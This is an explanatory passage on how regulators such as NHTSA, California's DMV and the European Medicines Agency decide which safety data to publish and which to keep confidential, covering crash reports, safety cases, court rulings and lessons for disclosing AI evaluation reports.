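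NHTSA found that the tyre lists could harm a manufacturer by revealing which cheaper tyres were similar in construction to its expensive ones. Drivers choosing tyres would want to know this. Under the confidentiality test, competitive harm could therefore include the ordinary effect of customers being better informed.

NHTSA released the first 11 characters of each 17-character vehicle identification number and withheld the last six. The first 11 indicate details such as the make, model year, engine type and factory, while the last six are a serial number. NHTSA and an industry group had both tested how easily someone could trace an owner from the full number, and NHTSA found names, addresses and dates of birth through a commercial legal database. Public Citizen replied that the number is visible on every dashboard and would let people check whether their own crash was in the data. NHTSA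 answered that people could normally recognise their crash from the date, state and model, since there were only about 30 reports per state each quarter. Withholding the six characters kept most of the report's research value while protecting the privacy of people who had been in a serious crash.

### Warranty claims and claims of death or injury

A warranty claim and a claim about a death can concern the same fault in the same part. NHTSA made the number of warranty claims confidential for every manufacturer but made no class determination on reports of deaths.

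NHTSA first considered what a competitor could learn from warranty numbers. A company can buy a rival's car and take it apart, but it cannot easily learn how the brakes perform in thousands of cars over several years. Warranty numbers would give it some of that information for free. It could see which supplier's parts failed least and estimate how much its rival spent on repairs. Independent parts makers could also see which components were likely to need replacing after the warranties ran out. The numbers were not public, and companies such as General Motors required even their suppliers to treat any warranty data they received as proprietary.

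NHTSA's other reason was that publication might reduce the information it received. Under the TREAD Act it can require manufacturers to report only information they already have, and it has no control over how generous their warranties are. At the time, Hyundai covered engines and transmissions for ten years or 100,000 miles, while Toyota covered them for five years or 60,000 miles. Longer warranties produce more claims, as do "good will" repairs, which a company pays for after the warranty has ended. If claim totals were public, a generous company might look as though it made unreliable cars. NHTSA expected such companies to reduce their warranties and good will repairs, which would leave customers with less cover and the agency with less data for detecting defects.

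NHTSA predicted that publication would lead manufacturers to reduce their warranty cover. It had industry statements to support this, but no example of a company that had done so. Public Citizen thought the prediction speculative, because manufacturers compete on warranties and would lose customers by cutting them. But when a regulator publishes a count that depends on how hard a company looks for faults, it can penalise the company that looks hardest. An AI developer that runs more safety tests than the law requires could face the same penalty if only the number of failures became public.

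Neither reason applied as well to deaths and injuries. People who blame a vehicle for a death often sue, and newspapers report the cases. NHTSA noted that much of this information was therefore already public, and that it was of doubtful use to competitors. It warned that a manufacturer would probably face a substantial burden in proving competitive harm. A manufacturer also has much less control over how many people blame it for a death than over its warranty terms, so publication is less likely to reduce the number of reports.

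But NHTSA expressly declined to decide whether the death and injury reports were public. It would release each report, apart from the six characters, unless the manufacturer asked for confidentiality, in which case staff would rule on the request. NHTSA expected most manufacturers other than tyre companies not to ask. Goodyear was already filing requests every quarter. This was manageable because there were only 23,647 reports of deaths and injuries in vehicles over the first 15 quarters, compared with 204 million warranty claims for light vehicles alone.

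NHTSA left reports of deaths out of the confidential classes mainly because courts and newspapers had already made much of their content public. The greater seriousness of a death played no part in the decision, since NHTSA believed Exemption 4 did not allow it to weigh competitive harm against the public's interest in the information.

### The litigation

The dispute over procedure began with a consultation in April 2002, before NHTSA had finished the early warning rule. According to NHTSA's 2003 rule, the agency asked whether to create new classes of information presumed not to cause competitive harm and, in general terms, whether to make class determinations for the early warning data. Public Citizen replied that complaints, warranty data and property damage claims belonged in such a class. In July 2003 NHTSA instead made complaints and warranty claims confidential, along with field reports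 and most production numbers. It added the tyre lists and the partial vehicle numbers in April 2004.

Public Citizen sued in the federal district court in Washington. In *Public Citizen v. Mineta*, decided on 31 March 2006, the court upheld NHTSA's power to decide confidentiality by category. According to NHTSA, the court considered that the agency needed limited categorical rules to run the programme effectively and was justified in using them to manage the tasks Congress had assigned it. But the court also held that NHTSA had not given the public adequate notice of the particular determinations or a proper chance to comment on them. It sent the rule back to the agency without deciding whether warranty claims or any other class met the test for confidentiality.

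An agency therefore has to tell people what it proposes to put in each category, so that they can object to a specific choice. Announcing that it is considering categories is not enough. EPA's 2010 consultation, which gave draft rulings and reasons for each category, came much closer to this standard.

The tyre companies' trade body, the Rubber Manufacturers Association, joined the case to seek a broader result. It argued that the TREAD Act itself made nearly all early warning data secret. Under the Act, NHTSA shall not disclose the data "pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless disclosure would help to carry out certain duties concerning defects and recalls. The association read this as a secrecy statute covered by FOIA's Exemption 3. NHTSA's Chief Counsel had rejected that reading in an internal memorandum of October 2000 because of how the provision refers to section 30167(b). NHTSA reported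 in 2003 that both Public Citizen and the main carmakers' association agreed with much of the memorandum.

On 31 July 2006 the district court ruled against the tyre companies, and they appealed. NHTSA had said that if the association won, the agency might exempt the early warning data in line with the appeals court's decision or abandon the class determinations as unnecessary. Reports of deaths could then have become secret too, so more was at stake than in the original suit. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit upheld the district court's decision that the TREAD Act provision did not remove the data from FOIA's ordinary rules. The appeal concerned only that provision, so NHTSA's authority to rule by category rested on the district court's decision of March 2006, which is weaker support than an appeals court ruling would have been.

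Without waiting for the appeal, NHTSA published new proposals on 31 October 2006, this time setting out each class and the reasons for it. It described them as largely similar to the earlier determinations and adopted them on 19 October 2007. Public Citizen had won a proper consultation but no change in the main categories. The process took almost five and a half years from the first consultation, which shows that an agency can lose far more time than it saves by hurrying the consultation on its categories.

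### The case for disclosure and NHTSA's reply

In the second consultation, Public Citizen still argued that NHTSA had no power to make such determinations, and it also disputed the evidence for them. The group said the reports contained basic totals and revealed no unnecessary details about a company's operations or plans. It argued that manufacturers would keep collecting complaints because complaints were valuable to them, and that they could hardly stop customers from complaining. It also said the Firestone deaths showed why the public needed to see the data and check whether NHTSA was investigating serious problems.

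The American Association for Justice, another respondent, argued that people need complaint data before they make an expensive purchase that could injure them, and that juries could use it too. Quality Control Systems argued for disclosure using NHTSA's own reasoning that competitors could use field reports to avoid one another's mistakes. It said this would reduce injuries, which NHTSA was responsible for preventing.

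NHTSA replied that Exemption 4 did not allow this argument. It relied on a 1999 decision in which the D.C. Circuit refused to let a requester strengthen its case by pointing to further public benefits of disclosure. As an alternative, NHTSA roughly weighed the benefits of disclosure against the harms and reached the same result. It said that most of the data did not indicate a defect and that nobody could identify a safety defect from complaint numbers alone. Publication would therefore do little for the public, while the loss of data would weaken NHTSA's own search for defects.

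That answer is in some tension with NHTSA's description of the complaint and warranty data as critical to finding defects. The two statements are compatible if the numbers are useful mainly for prompting further questions, since NHTSA, unlike the public, can demand answers from manufacturers. But outside researchers could have used the same numbers to ask why NHTSA had not investigated a particular model. NHTSA replied to Public Citizen that the early warning programme was meant to help the agency carry out its duties, and that public monitoring was not part of its purpose.

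NHTSA also had to explain why it published complaint and warranty numbers during defect investigations. It answered that an investigation concerns one alleged problem in a few models, whereas the early warning data allow comparisons across the whole industry and are updated every quarter. NHTSA's figures remain separate for each company and model, unlike the combined totals that EPA publishes, so a larger collection reveals more. Combining data makes them safer to publish only if readers can no longer pick out the individual entries.

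The agency repeatedly noted that its critics had supplied no facts to rebut the manufacturers. Public Citizen had filed its comments almost a month after the deadline. Yet the manufacturers held nearly all the evidence about what their data were worth and how they used them. Outsiders can object during a consultation, but they may be unable to test a company's prediction of harm without seeing the information it wants to keep secret.

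### The 2007 categories after *Argus Leader*

NHTSA tied its commercial classes to the *National Parks* test, which was the law at the time. It chose the phrase "is likely to cause" in the 2007 wording of Appendix C to match the test's ground of substantial competitive harm. For complaints, warranty claims and field reports, it also relied on the test's other ground, the risk of receiving less information. In 2019 *Argus Leader* replaced the test with one based mainly on whether the owner keeps the information private.

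Appendix C would remain in force under the new legal test until NHTSA amended it or a court set it aside. But a court hearing a FOIA case decides for itself whether an exemption applies, so NHTSA would have to defend a refusal to release warranty numbers under the new test. That should be easier than before, because the 2007 record contains many statements from manufacturers that they guard these data, and the appendix looks like the kind of express assurance that the Department of Justice accepts. NHTSA would still need evidence that companies currently keep the information private. The old findings about competitors could help it meet FOIA's separate requirement to foresee harm from disclosure.

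The effect on the reports of deaths and injuries is less predictable. In 2007 NHTSA thought that manufacturers would struggle to keep these reports confidential because they would have to prove competitive harm. *Argus Leader* removed that requirement. A manufacturer could now argue that it has never published its full list of claims, even though some of the lawsuits are public. But NHTSA had announced that it would release these reports unless a company objected. Advance notice of publication may defeat a confidentiality claim, but it is unclear whether a notice that invites objections is definite enough.

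A class determination can therefore stay in force after the law changes, even if the reasons given for it become obsolete. Data outside every class can also become easier to withhold without any change to the regulation. An agency that wants certain safety data to stay public despite such a change would need a binding rule that says so, backed by a statute if the data might include trade secrets.

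## Automated vehicles: crash reports and safety cases

In June 2021 NHTSA began ordering companies to report crashes that happened while software was doing some or all of the driving. Its approach to confidentiality was almost the opposite of the one in its early warning programme. It announced that nearly every field in the reports would be public and let companies claim confidentiality for only three: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash. Those three fields are among the most useful for judging the software, and the Washington Post has sued to see them.

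Regulators have also asked developers of driving software for fuller documents, including safety cases. California's vehicle regulator received detailed answers about safety from Waymo and was later in court over them. NHTSA proposed a national programme based on safety cases in January 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026.

### The Standing General Order

The reporting duty comes from a Standing General Order, which NHTSA serves on named manufacturers and operators. NHTSA issued the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. It covers automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer and control speed at the same time but need a human driver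 to supervise them throughout.

A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. The same deadline applies if a crash involving an automated driving system leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report many less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, but don't have to report such crashes for Level 2 systems.

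NHTSA ruled in the order itself that only the three fields could contain confidential business information. It reasoned that the police and its own crash databases already make the kind of information requested in the other fields widely available. Citing *Argus Leader*, it added that it intends to publish that information and gives companies "no assurance" to the contrary. Several district courts have accepted that this kind of advance notice defeats a later claim of confidentiality. In 2003, NHTSA thought a list of public data was redundant, but since *Argus Leader* an agency that wants to publish has had more reason to say so beforehand.

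Under the order, NHTSA rules on each claim for the other three fields under Part 512. To make a claim, a company ticks a box beside the field. For the version and the operating limits, the software then replaces the whole answer in the public copy with a redaction notice. For the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to protect, or the claim is invalid. The company must also email NHTSA's lawyers a letter of justification, a certificate and both versions of the report. The order warns that ticking the box does not guarantee confidentiality and that claims should be narrow.

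Companies could already claim confidentiality for the same three fields before the 2025 amendment, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023). The amendment mainly changed which crashes companies report and how quickly. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice of 31 July, explains that some types of crash had seldom led to follow-up. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA still received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA says its contacts with companies under the amended order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

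The order will expire in April 2028, three years after its issue, unless NHTSA renews it. In July 2026 NHTSA was still drafting a proposed rule to make the reporting duty permanent. The consultation on that rule would be an obvious time to reconsider the three fields.

### What the public file leaves out

The reports NHTSA publishes on its website show which company reported a crash, how serious it was, how the vehicle was moving beforehand and whether the air bags deployed. When a company successfully claims confidentiality for all three fields, the published report shows little about why the crash happened.

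| Field | What a competitor might learn | What a safety researcher might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Which releases perform well and which perform badly | Whether crashes became more or less common after an update |
| Whether the vehicle was within its operating limits | Where a rival's system struggles, if there are enough reports to compare | Whether the system failed in conditions it was designed for or was in use outside them |
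| Narrative | How the system detected a hazard and responded | What the system, the driver and other road users did, and in what order |

Competitors and researchers want the same facts for different purposes. The Drive reported in 2025 that Tesla, in its defence against the Post's suit, argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. A researcher checking whether a new version was safer would make the same assessment. Redaction cannot easily keep this information from competitors while leaving the data useful to researchers, because the commercially sensitive fact is how well the product avoids crashes.

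An investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility shows why the software version matters. Tesla had updated the software that detects when the system's view of the road is degraded. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if the vehicles had had it. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. The version field records only a name or other designator, so even a regulator that can read it may need to ask what changed between versions.

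In a separate investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA asked for the software version for every incident and a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation, according to Electrek (2026). A company can make another confidentiality claim for whatever it sends in response. In March 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA to protect marked material about eight incidents already reported under the order (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Deciding which fields on the crash form are confidential therefore doesn't settle whether later documents are, and those often contain more detail.

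Consumer Reports, a product-testing and advocacy group, objected to the three exceptions when NHTSA sought to extend the reporting programme. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls the narrative valuable for understanding how a crash occurred and warns that companies can redact potentially critical details.

Publishing all three fields would still not give readers a crash rate, because the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. NHTSA also cautions that several companies may report the same crash with different values. Tesla could fairly object that a version used by a million cars will appear in more reports than one used by a thousand, and that readers may mistake this for a difference in safety. But the usual remedy is to publish the number of miles as well. NHTSA could also replace each version's name with a code,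 so that readers could still group crashes by version. The codes would protect little if people could match them to the dates of known updates, and readers could still compare how Tesla's versions perform, which Tesla objects to.

### The Washington Post's suit

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA under FOIA in 2024 for records on the safety of vehicles with driver assistance systems, including withheld parts of the crash data. Tesla joined NHTSA in opposing disclosure. On 25 March 2026 a federal district judge in Washington ruled partly in their favour (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026).

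*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's version information and crash narratives under FOIA Exemption 4, finding that disclosure would cause competitive harm. The judge also found that NHTSA had not justified withholding Tesla's answers about operating limits, or any of these three fields for other manufacturers. The judge left undecided whether releasing Tesla's operating-limits data would foreseeably harm the company, because there was a genuine factual dispute on that point.

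The Post had pointed out that Tesla drivers can see data about their own cars on a touchscreen or phone. The judge did not accept that this made the collected data public, because a driver knows the version in one car, while NHTSA's spreadsheet links versions to crashes across the country. NHTSA had made a similar point about its early warning data.

Tesla's success depended heavily on evidence about Tesla itself. The judge said that the particular company's customary treatment of the information matters, and that industry practice does not settle the question. Tesla's submission filled gaps in NHTSA's declaration. For the other manufacturers, NHTSA relied on their confidentiality requests and its earlier decisions to grant them. The judge accepted these as signs of how companies treated the data but ruled them insufficient without more evidence.

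This makes it harder for an agency to rule on a whole class at once. NHTSA can collect evidence from an industry, write a rule and promise confidentiality to everyone in it, but under this judge's approach it would still need evidence about each company whose data it withheld under Exemption 4. In *Argus Leader*, by contrast, a few witnesses gave evidence for the whole trade. A single district court ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeals court might allow an agency to use representative evidence. Until one does, an agency would be wise to make companies confirm, when they file, that they keep the protected fields private. A short declaration on the form would take much less work than a full letter of justification.

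The judge also gave some weight to NHTSA's past conduct. The agency had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and Tesla had come to rely on this. The order commits NHTSA only to considering confidentiality claims on the three fields, but years of similar decisions had made the outcome fairly predictable. NHTSA had in effect created a confidential category for Tesla without the public consultation that the court in *Public Citizen v. Mineta* required for the agency's early warning classes. The Post could contest the practice only by suing.

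An earlier decision shows how much depends on what a requester disputes. In *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the Justice Department's summary of a ruling from the same court, the requester did not deny that Tesla kept the information private or that NHTSA had promised secrecy. He argued instead that similar information had appeared in news stories and leaks, and the judge let NHTSA withhold the material. The Post, however, challenged the evidence of confidentiality, and NHTSA's case proved weak for every company except Tesla.

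The Post also wanted the exact location of each crash. Location is not one of the three fields that companies may claim as confidential, but NHTSA withheld it under a separate FOIA exemption that protects personal privacy. The judge thought the privacy interest looked small, since the spreadsheet does not itself identify anyone, and found the public interest "not insignificant", but needed more information before weighing the two. NHTSA's list of public fields dealt only with commercial secrecy, so it did not settle whether location could be withheld for privacy. A regulator that designates a field as public needs to state whether it has also considered privacy and security.

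### Waymo's permit application in California

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can carry passengers in driverless cars in the state. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, explained in its application how its vehicles would operate and then answered the DMV's follow-up questions. In 2021 a member of the public, whom the DMV did not name, requested these records under the California Public Records Act.

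The DMV let Waymo mark redactions and sent the requester the redacted version. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV left it to Waymo to seek a court order against fuller disclosure. Waymo sued the DMV in Sacramento County Superior Court in January 2022, in the state equivalent of a reverse FOIA suit.

Waymo wanted to withhold details of how its cars would handle emergencies, when remote staff would step in, and what the company would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to. The redactions also covered the cars' limits on San Francisco's hills, tight curves and tunnels, and Waymo's analysis of past collisions. The company argued that these were trade secrets that had taken years and a lot of money to develop, and warned that disclosure would make companies less willing to give regulators detailed answers.

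Much of this material would belong in a safety case. From it, a rival could learn which driving problems Waymo had solved and how, and someone living on a steep street in San Francisco could learn whether the cars were fit to drive there. The DMV could examine the answers before deciding on the permit, but outsiders could not check whether the DMV had asked the right questions or accepted weak answers.

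In February 2022 the court granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the DMV from releasing Waymo's disputed material. A preliminary injunction preserves the status quo while a case continues, and a California trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Later applicants and requesters therefore could not rely on the decision to know which parts of an application were public.

The DMV proposed a broad revision of its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2025. The main changes it announced concerned heavy trucks, permit stages and company data reporting. A confidentiality schedule attached to the application form would have addressed the problem in Waymo's case more directly. For example, it could have made a plain list of operating limits public and kept the engineering explanation of each limit confidential.

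### AV STEP

NHTSA came closer to a regular system for receiving safety cases when it published its proposal for AV STEP on 15 January 2025. The proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), describes a voluntary national programme for vehicles with automated driving systems. Companies that joined and reported might obtain exemptions from federal vehicle standards, many of which assume a human driver.

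Manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and the firms that integrate these systems could apply. According to Covington (2025), another law firm, an applicant would have to submit a safety case demonstrating that the technology was safe for its intended use. It would also have to agree to an independent assessment of both the technology and the company's safety management system, and give NHTSA the results. Assessing the management system matters because driving software changes after approval, and a good safety case for the current version is little evidence of how the company will test the next one.

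Participants would keep reporting after admission, filing quarterly reports, reports triggered by particular events, and reports of larger changes to their operations. According to National Law Review, the reports would include the number of vehicles, miles travelled, contact with other objects or people, and occasions when staff had to recover a vehicle. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) adds violations of traffic law and the exact locations where vehicles operated. The mileage figures would have provided a basis for calculating rates, which the crash order lacks.

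NHTSA planned to report publicly on every application and participant itself, using a subset of the information it gathered, so readers would have relied on the agency's choice of what to include. This would have been easier on applicants than publishing the safety case, and NHTSA could have written in terms a non-engineer would understand. But a summary would not have let an outside engineer follow the argument from claim to evidence. Anyone wanting the rest would have had to make a FOIA request, subject to Exemption 4. The independent assessor's results could also have fallen under that exemption, because a company would have submitted them.

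NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing the consultation comments, its own re-evaluation and progress on other initiatives. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the reasons. NHTSA had wanted the programme to cover a substantial share of driverless operations, but the responses suggested that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, said the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Another industry coalition said the programme would add restrictions with no meaningful regulatory or safety benefit. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, thought the programme should be mandatory because unproven technology should not operate on unpredictable public roads. Respondents also disagreed about the independent assessors, whom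 NHTSA considered essential to the programme, and about how to divide responsibility between federal and state governments.

Crowell & Moring emphasises reporting burdens more than fear of disclosure, so the failure of AV STEP is weak evidence that companies refuse to write safety cases unless a regulator keeps them secret. It does show that when a voluntary programme requires publication, a company that dislikes the terms can stay out, leaving the public with neither the safety case nor the summary.

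### Safety cases and exemptions after AV STEP

NHTSA has continued to obtain safety information through individual exemptions. On 30 July 2026 it granted the robotaxi company Zoox its first such exemption for a passenger vehicle with an automated driving system and no manual controls. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* notes that the exemption depends on continued data reporting. The law requires NHTSA to announce each application for such an exemption, invite comments and publish its decision. The public can therefore comment before NHTSA approves the vehicles, although a company can still claim confidentiality for parts of what it files.

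NHTSA now puts a permanent condition of these exemptions in the published decision and the detailed operating terms in a separate authorisation, which it can revise. It made this change because it found that a single set of fixed terms was often impractical. An automated driving system's capabilities can improve dramatically during a vehicle's life, and a small, slow service in one area may later expand to do quite different things. The same reason applies to confidentiality rules, so a stable rule could define the categories while a shorter schedule, updated with the software, assigns particular items to them. The public would need to see each revision of the schedule, or the agency could change what is secret without anyone noticing.

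Safety cases may also become routine through international rules. On 24 June 2026 the United States voted with China, Japan and European countries to adopt a global technical regulation on automated driving, alongside a matching UN regulation. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. The vote does not by itself create a duty in American law. NHTSA began work on its own performance requirements in March, and American vehicle standards must be stated in objective terms with objective tests. A safety case fits poorly into such standards because it is a structured argument that an official has to judge. A manufacturer might therefore file a full safety case with an authority in Europe and only test results in the United States. European rules on access to documents would then determine how much of the argument anyone else could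 read.

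## Medicines and food in Europe: lists applied to scientific dossiers

An AI safety case is more like an application to sell a new medicine than like a crash report. Companies write both to persuade officials that a product is safe enough, and both run to many pages of prose and data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, decides what to publish using a guide that goes through the standard application heading by heading. At the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food, companies can ask for secrecy only for items on a short list in legislation. Both agencies still rule on individual claims, but the guide and the list have narrowed what a company can argue about.

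### The medicines dossier, heading by heading

EMA and the national medicines agencies adopted the first version of their guide on 9 March 2012. They wanted to apply the same principles across Europe and to cope with a growing number of requests for clinical and safety data, according to EMA's *European medicines regulators agree a common, Europe-wide approach* (2012). The 24 companies, associations and other organisations that commented on the draft generally supported releasing clinical data, but drug companies had concerns about non-clinical data, which come from laboratory and animal studies. Under the guide, the agencies would withhold details of contracts, manufacturing and the synthesis of the active ingredient, as BioCentury's *EMA finalizes guidance on MAA transparency* reported. They would generally release clinical and non-clinical trial reports, with possible exceptions.

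A guide of this kind is possible because applicants organise their dossiers in an agreed format, the Common Technical Document. Its five modules cover administrative information, summaries, quality and manufacturing, non-clinical studies and clinical studies. EMA therefore knows what sort of material belongs under "Toxicology" before it sees what a company has written there. EPA could predict less about the free-form papers on which it declined to rule in advance.

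The agencies adopted a revised guide on 12 December 2024 (EMA, 2024). It marks some headings "Not expected", meaning that experience since 2012 suggests they are unlikely to contain confidential business information. For other headings, it lists items that may be confidential. The table gives a sample, and its last column shows the guide's likely effect in practice.

| Heading | What may be commercially confidential | Likely result |
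|---|---|---|
| Product characteristics, labelling and package leaflet | Not expected | Released |
| List of all clinical studies | Not expected | Released |
| Reports of controlled clinical trials | Future development plans, details of contracts, any manufacturing data | Mostly released |
| Toxicology studies | Future plans, detailed analytical methods, suppliers, details of facilities | Mostly released |
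| Risk-management system | Sales and patient exposure by country, projected exposure, future plans | Released without those items |
| Description of the manufacturing process | Steps, reagents, equipment, operating parameters, production scale | Details withheld if the company justifies it |
| Answers to the regulator's questions | Depends on the question | Judged individually |

For manufacturing, EMA distinguishes between general and detailed information. The public can learn that a company produces a drug in *E. coli* or hamster ovary cells, but the company may be able to keep the operating conditions of the fermentation secret. Similarly, the company cannot hide whether it has validated its process, although the validation details may be confidential. EMA treats clinical evidence much more openly. By default, it does not consider information about clinical and non-clinical development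 confidential, and it considers exceptions only for specific elements in substantiated cases. A regulator that applied the manufacturing approach to an AI evaluation report would disclose that a test took place but withhold the results, whereas one that applied the clinical approach would publish the results.

The guide also covers which names to publish. EMA generally discloses the names of people with legally defined responsibilities, such as a trial's principal investigator, unless there is evidence that disclosure could put them at risk. It advises companies to leave other employees' names out of the dossier and removes any that appear. For trial participants, EMA considers whether details that are harmless on their own could together identify someone. A patient's age and country are more likely to identify them in a small trial of a rare disease than in a large trial of a common one.

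EMA defines some of the categories so that confidentiality ends at a particular event, without any need for a scheduled review. Details of ongoing studies in children may be confidential until the company completes its agreed research plan for children. A use of the drug that the company and regulators agreed on during scientific advice stops being confidential when the related procedure ends.

The guide is much less binding than NHTSA's class determination for warranty data. A company that wants information withheld must still explain how access could "specifically and actually" undermine its economic interest or competitive position, and officials must assess that explanation. They can also examine any document themselves, and EMA may consider whether an overriding public interest justifies releasing confidential information. General appeals to transparency do not establish such an interest.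 NHTSA believed that US law did not allow it to weigh the public interest in this way under Exemption 4.

During the consultation on the revision, the drug industry's European federation asked the agencies to withhold all of the quality module and the summaries of quality and non-clinical data, saying these sections typically contain a high proportion of confidential information (EFPIA, 2024). The adopted guide still classifies the contents of these sections item by item. A blanket exemption would have been quicker to apply, but it would have hidden material that the guide treats as public, such as the type of test methods a manufacturer uses and the storage conditions of the finished product.

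The 2024 revision also extended the guide from authorised medicines to rejected and withdrawn applications, which the 2012 version had left to each authority's existing practice. The guide now applies in all three cases once the procedure is over, so outsiders can use the same rules to request the documents a regulator saw before it refused a drug.

### Publishing clinical reports under Policy 0070

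Under its Policy 0070, EMA publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. It issued detailed instructions for companies in March 2016. EMA sends the company an invitation letter, and the company returns a package of documents with its proposed redactions marked, along with a completed justification table. EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* explains each column of the table, starting with the page number and section title. EMA reviews the proposed redactions before publishing the reports.

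EMA rejects the redaction of entire paragraphs or pages and of anything already public, according to Certara, a company that helps drug developers prepare these documents. For each redaction, the developer should explain how disclosure would undermine its economic interests. The developer therefore has to identify the sensitive words within a passage, which is slow in a long report but leaves the surrounding text readable.

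Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that EMA has rejected most proposed commercial redactions. The statement appears only in a picture caption, without a percentage or the number of proposals, so it supports no more than a general impression that EMA reviews claims strictly. Even an exact rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a high rate could mean that companies claim too much or that EMA protects too little, and neither could be ruled out without reading the disputed passages.

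The same article reports advice from a senior official at the drug company Janssen that the safest way to protect confidential information was to leave it out of the clinical report. If companies follow that advice, there will be fewer redactions, but the public will learn no more. EMA need not lose any information, as long as companies include it elsewhere in the dossier. An AI regulator would likewise need to check that anything missing from the public section of an evaluation report appeared in the confidential one.

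EMA suspended Policy 0070 in 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam. Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* gives business continuity as the reason. EMA restarted publication in September 2023, nearly five years later. The first stage covered new active substances and applications that received a negative opinion or that the company withdrew, according to ProductLife Group's *Getting ready EMA Policy 0070 clinical data publication relaunch*. EMA planned to extend the policy in 2024 to generic drugs, new uses of existing drugs and other applications. It was still updating the instructions in May 2025, according to its *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025).

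The restart also changed the timetable. EMA previously had to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine. Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data* says EMA now has to publish within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion, which comes before the Commission's decision. For medicines assessed during the suspension, ProductLife Group says EMA had no plan to request the clinical data, while Mondaq says EMA would try to find a reasonable approach to publishing it.

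The suspension shows that a staff shortage can interrupt proactive publication when staff must review redactions. Policy 0070 was EMA's own policy, so EMA could stop applying it when resources were short. People could still request reports during the suspension, because that right comes from legislation and EMA could not suspend it, but they had to know that a report existed and wait for EMA to consult the company.

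### The general presumption and the 2020 judgments

The right to request documents comes from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. An EU institution must normally examine each requested document to see whether an exception applies. For medicines, the main exceptions protect commercial interests and the institution's decision-making. A general presumption of confidentiality removes the duty to examine each document of a given kind, although the requester may try to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption.

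EU judges apply the presumption strictly because it departs from the normal duty. The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two main courts, collected the factors that earlier judgments had relied on. The documents must be of the same kind. Judges have mostly asked whether access would stop a procedure from working properly, and in the cases that established presumptions, the documents belonged to the file of an ongoing procedure. Judges have also asked whether separate legislation governs access to the file, as it does in competition investigations.

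Drug companies tried to bring their dossiers within these rules. PTC Therapeutics' drug Translarna, for the genetic disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in July 2014. Regulators can grant this kind of authorisation for an unmet medical need before the clinical data are complete. A year later, another pharmaceutical company asked EMA for the report of the main clinical trial. EMA consulted PTC, which asked it to keep the entire report confidential. When EMA refused, PTC declined to propose redactions to specific passages.

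EMA then made its own redactions. It removed batch numbers, materials and equipment, exploratory tests, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and references to discussions with the US drug regulator about the trial's design. It also removed dates that could help identify patients. In November 2015 it decided to release the rest. Most of these redactions match items in the later guide, so officials can evidently apply such categories to a clinical report even when the company refuses to help.

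PTC asked the General Court to annul the decision. It argued that EU medicines law already set out carefully what EMA should publish, so everything else in the dossier should be presumed confidential. It also argued that redacting a report line by line was extremely burdensome, which supported treating the whole document as a class. EPA had also cited workload to justify its class determinations, but those made many fields public, whereas PTC's presumption would have favoured only secrecy.

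The General Court rejected PTC's case in February 2018. On the same day it dismissed MSD Animal Health's attempt to stop EMA from releasing toxicity studies of Bravecto, a treatment for fleas and ticks in dogs. European Biotechnology's *EU General Court rejects industry's confidentiality claims* reports that five studies were in dispute. Both companies appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

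Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the cases, sided with the companies. cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* reports that he proposed setting aside the PTC judgment. Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, wrote in *A busy week at the Court of Justice* that his opinion could undo years of work on openness in clinical trials. The Court did not follow his advice and dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020.

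The Court reasoned that an institution may rely on a presumption of confidentiality but can always examine a document individually instead (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020). EMA had examined the reports and redacted some passages, so the companies could not complain that it should have presumed everything confidential. The ruling does not stop a more secretive agency from trying to presume such reports confidential, although it would have to satisfy the strict conditions that the General Court described.

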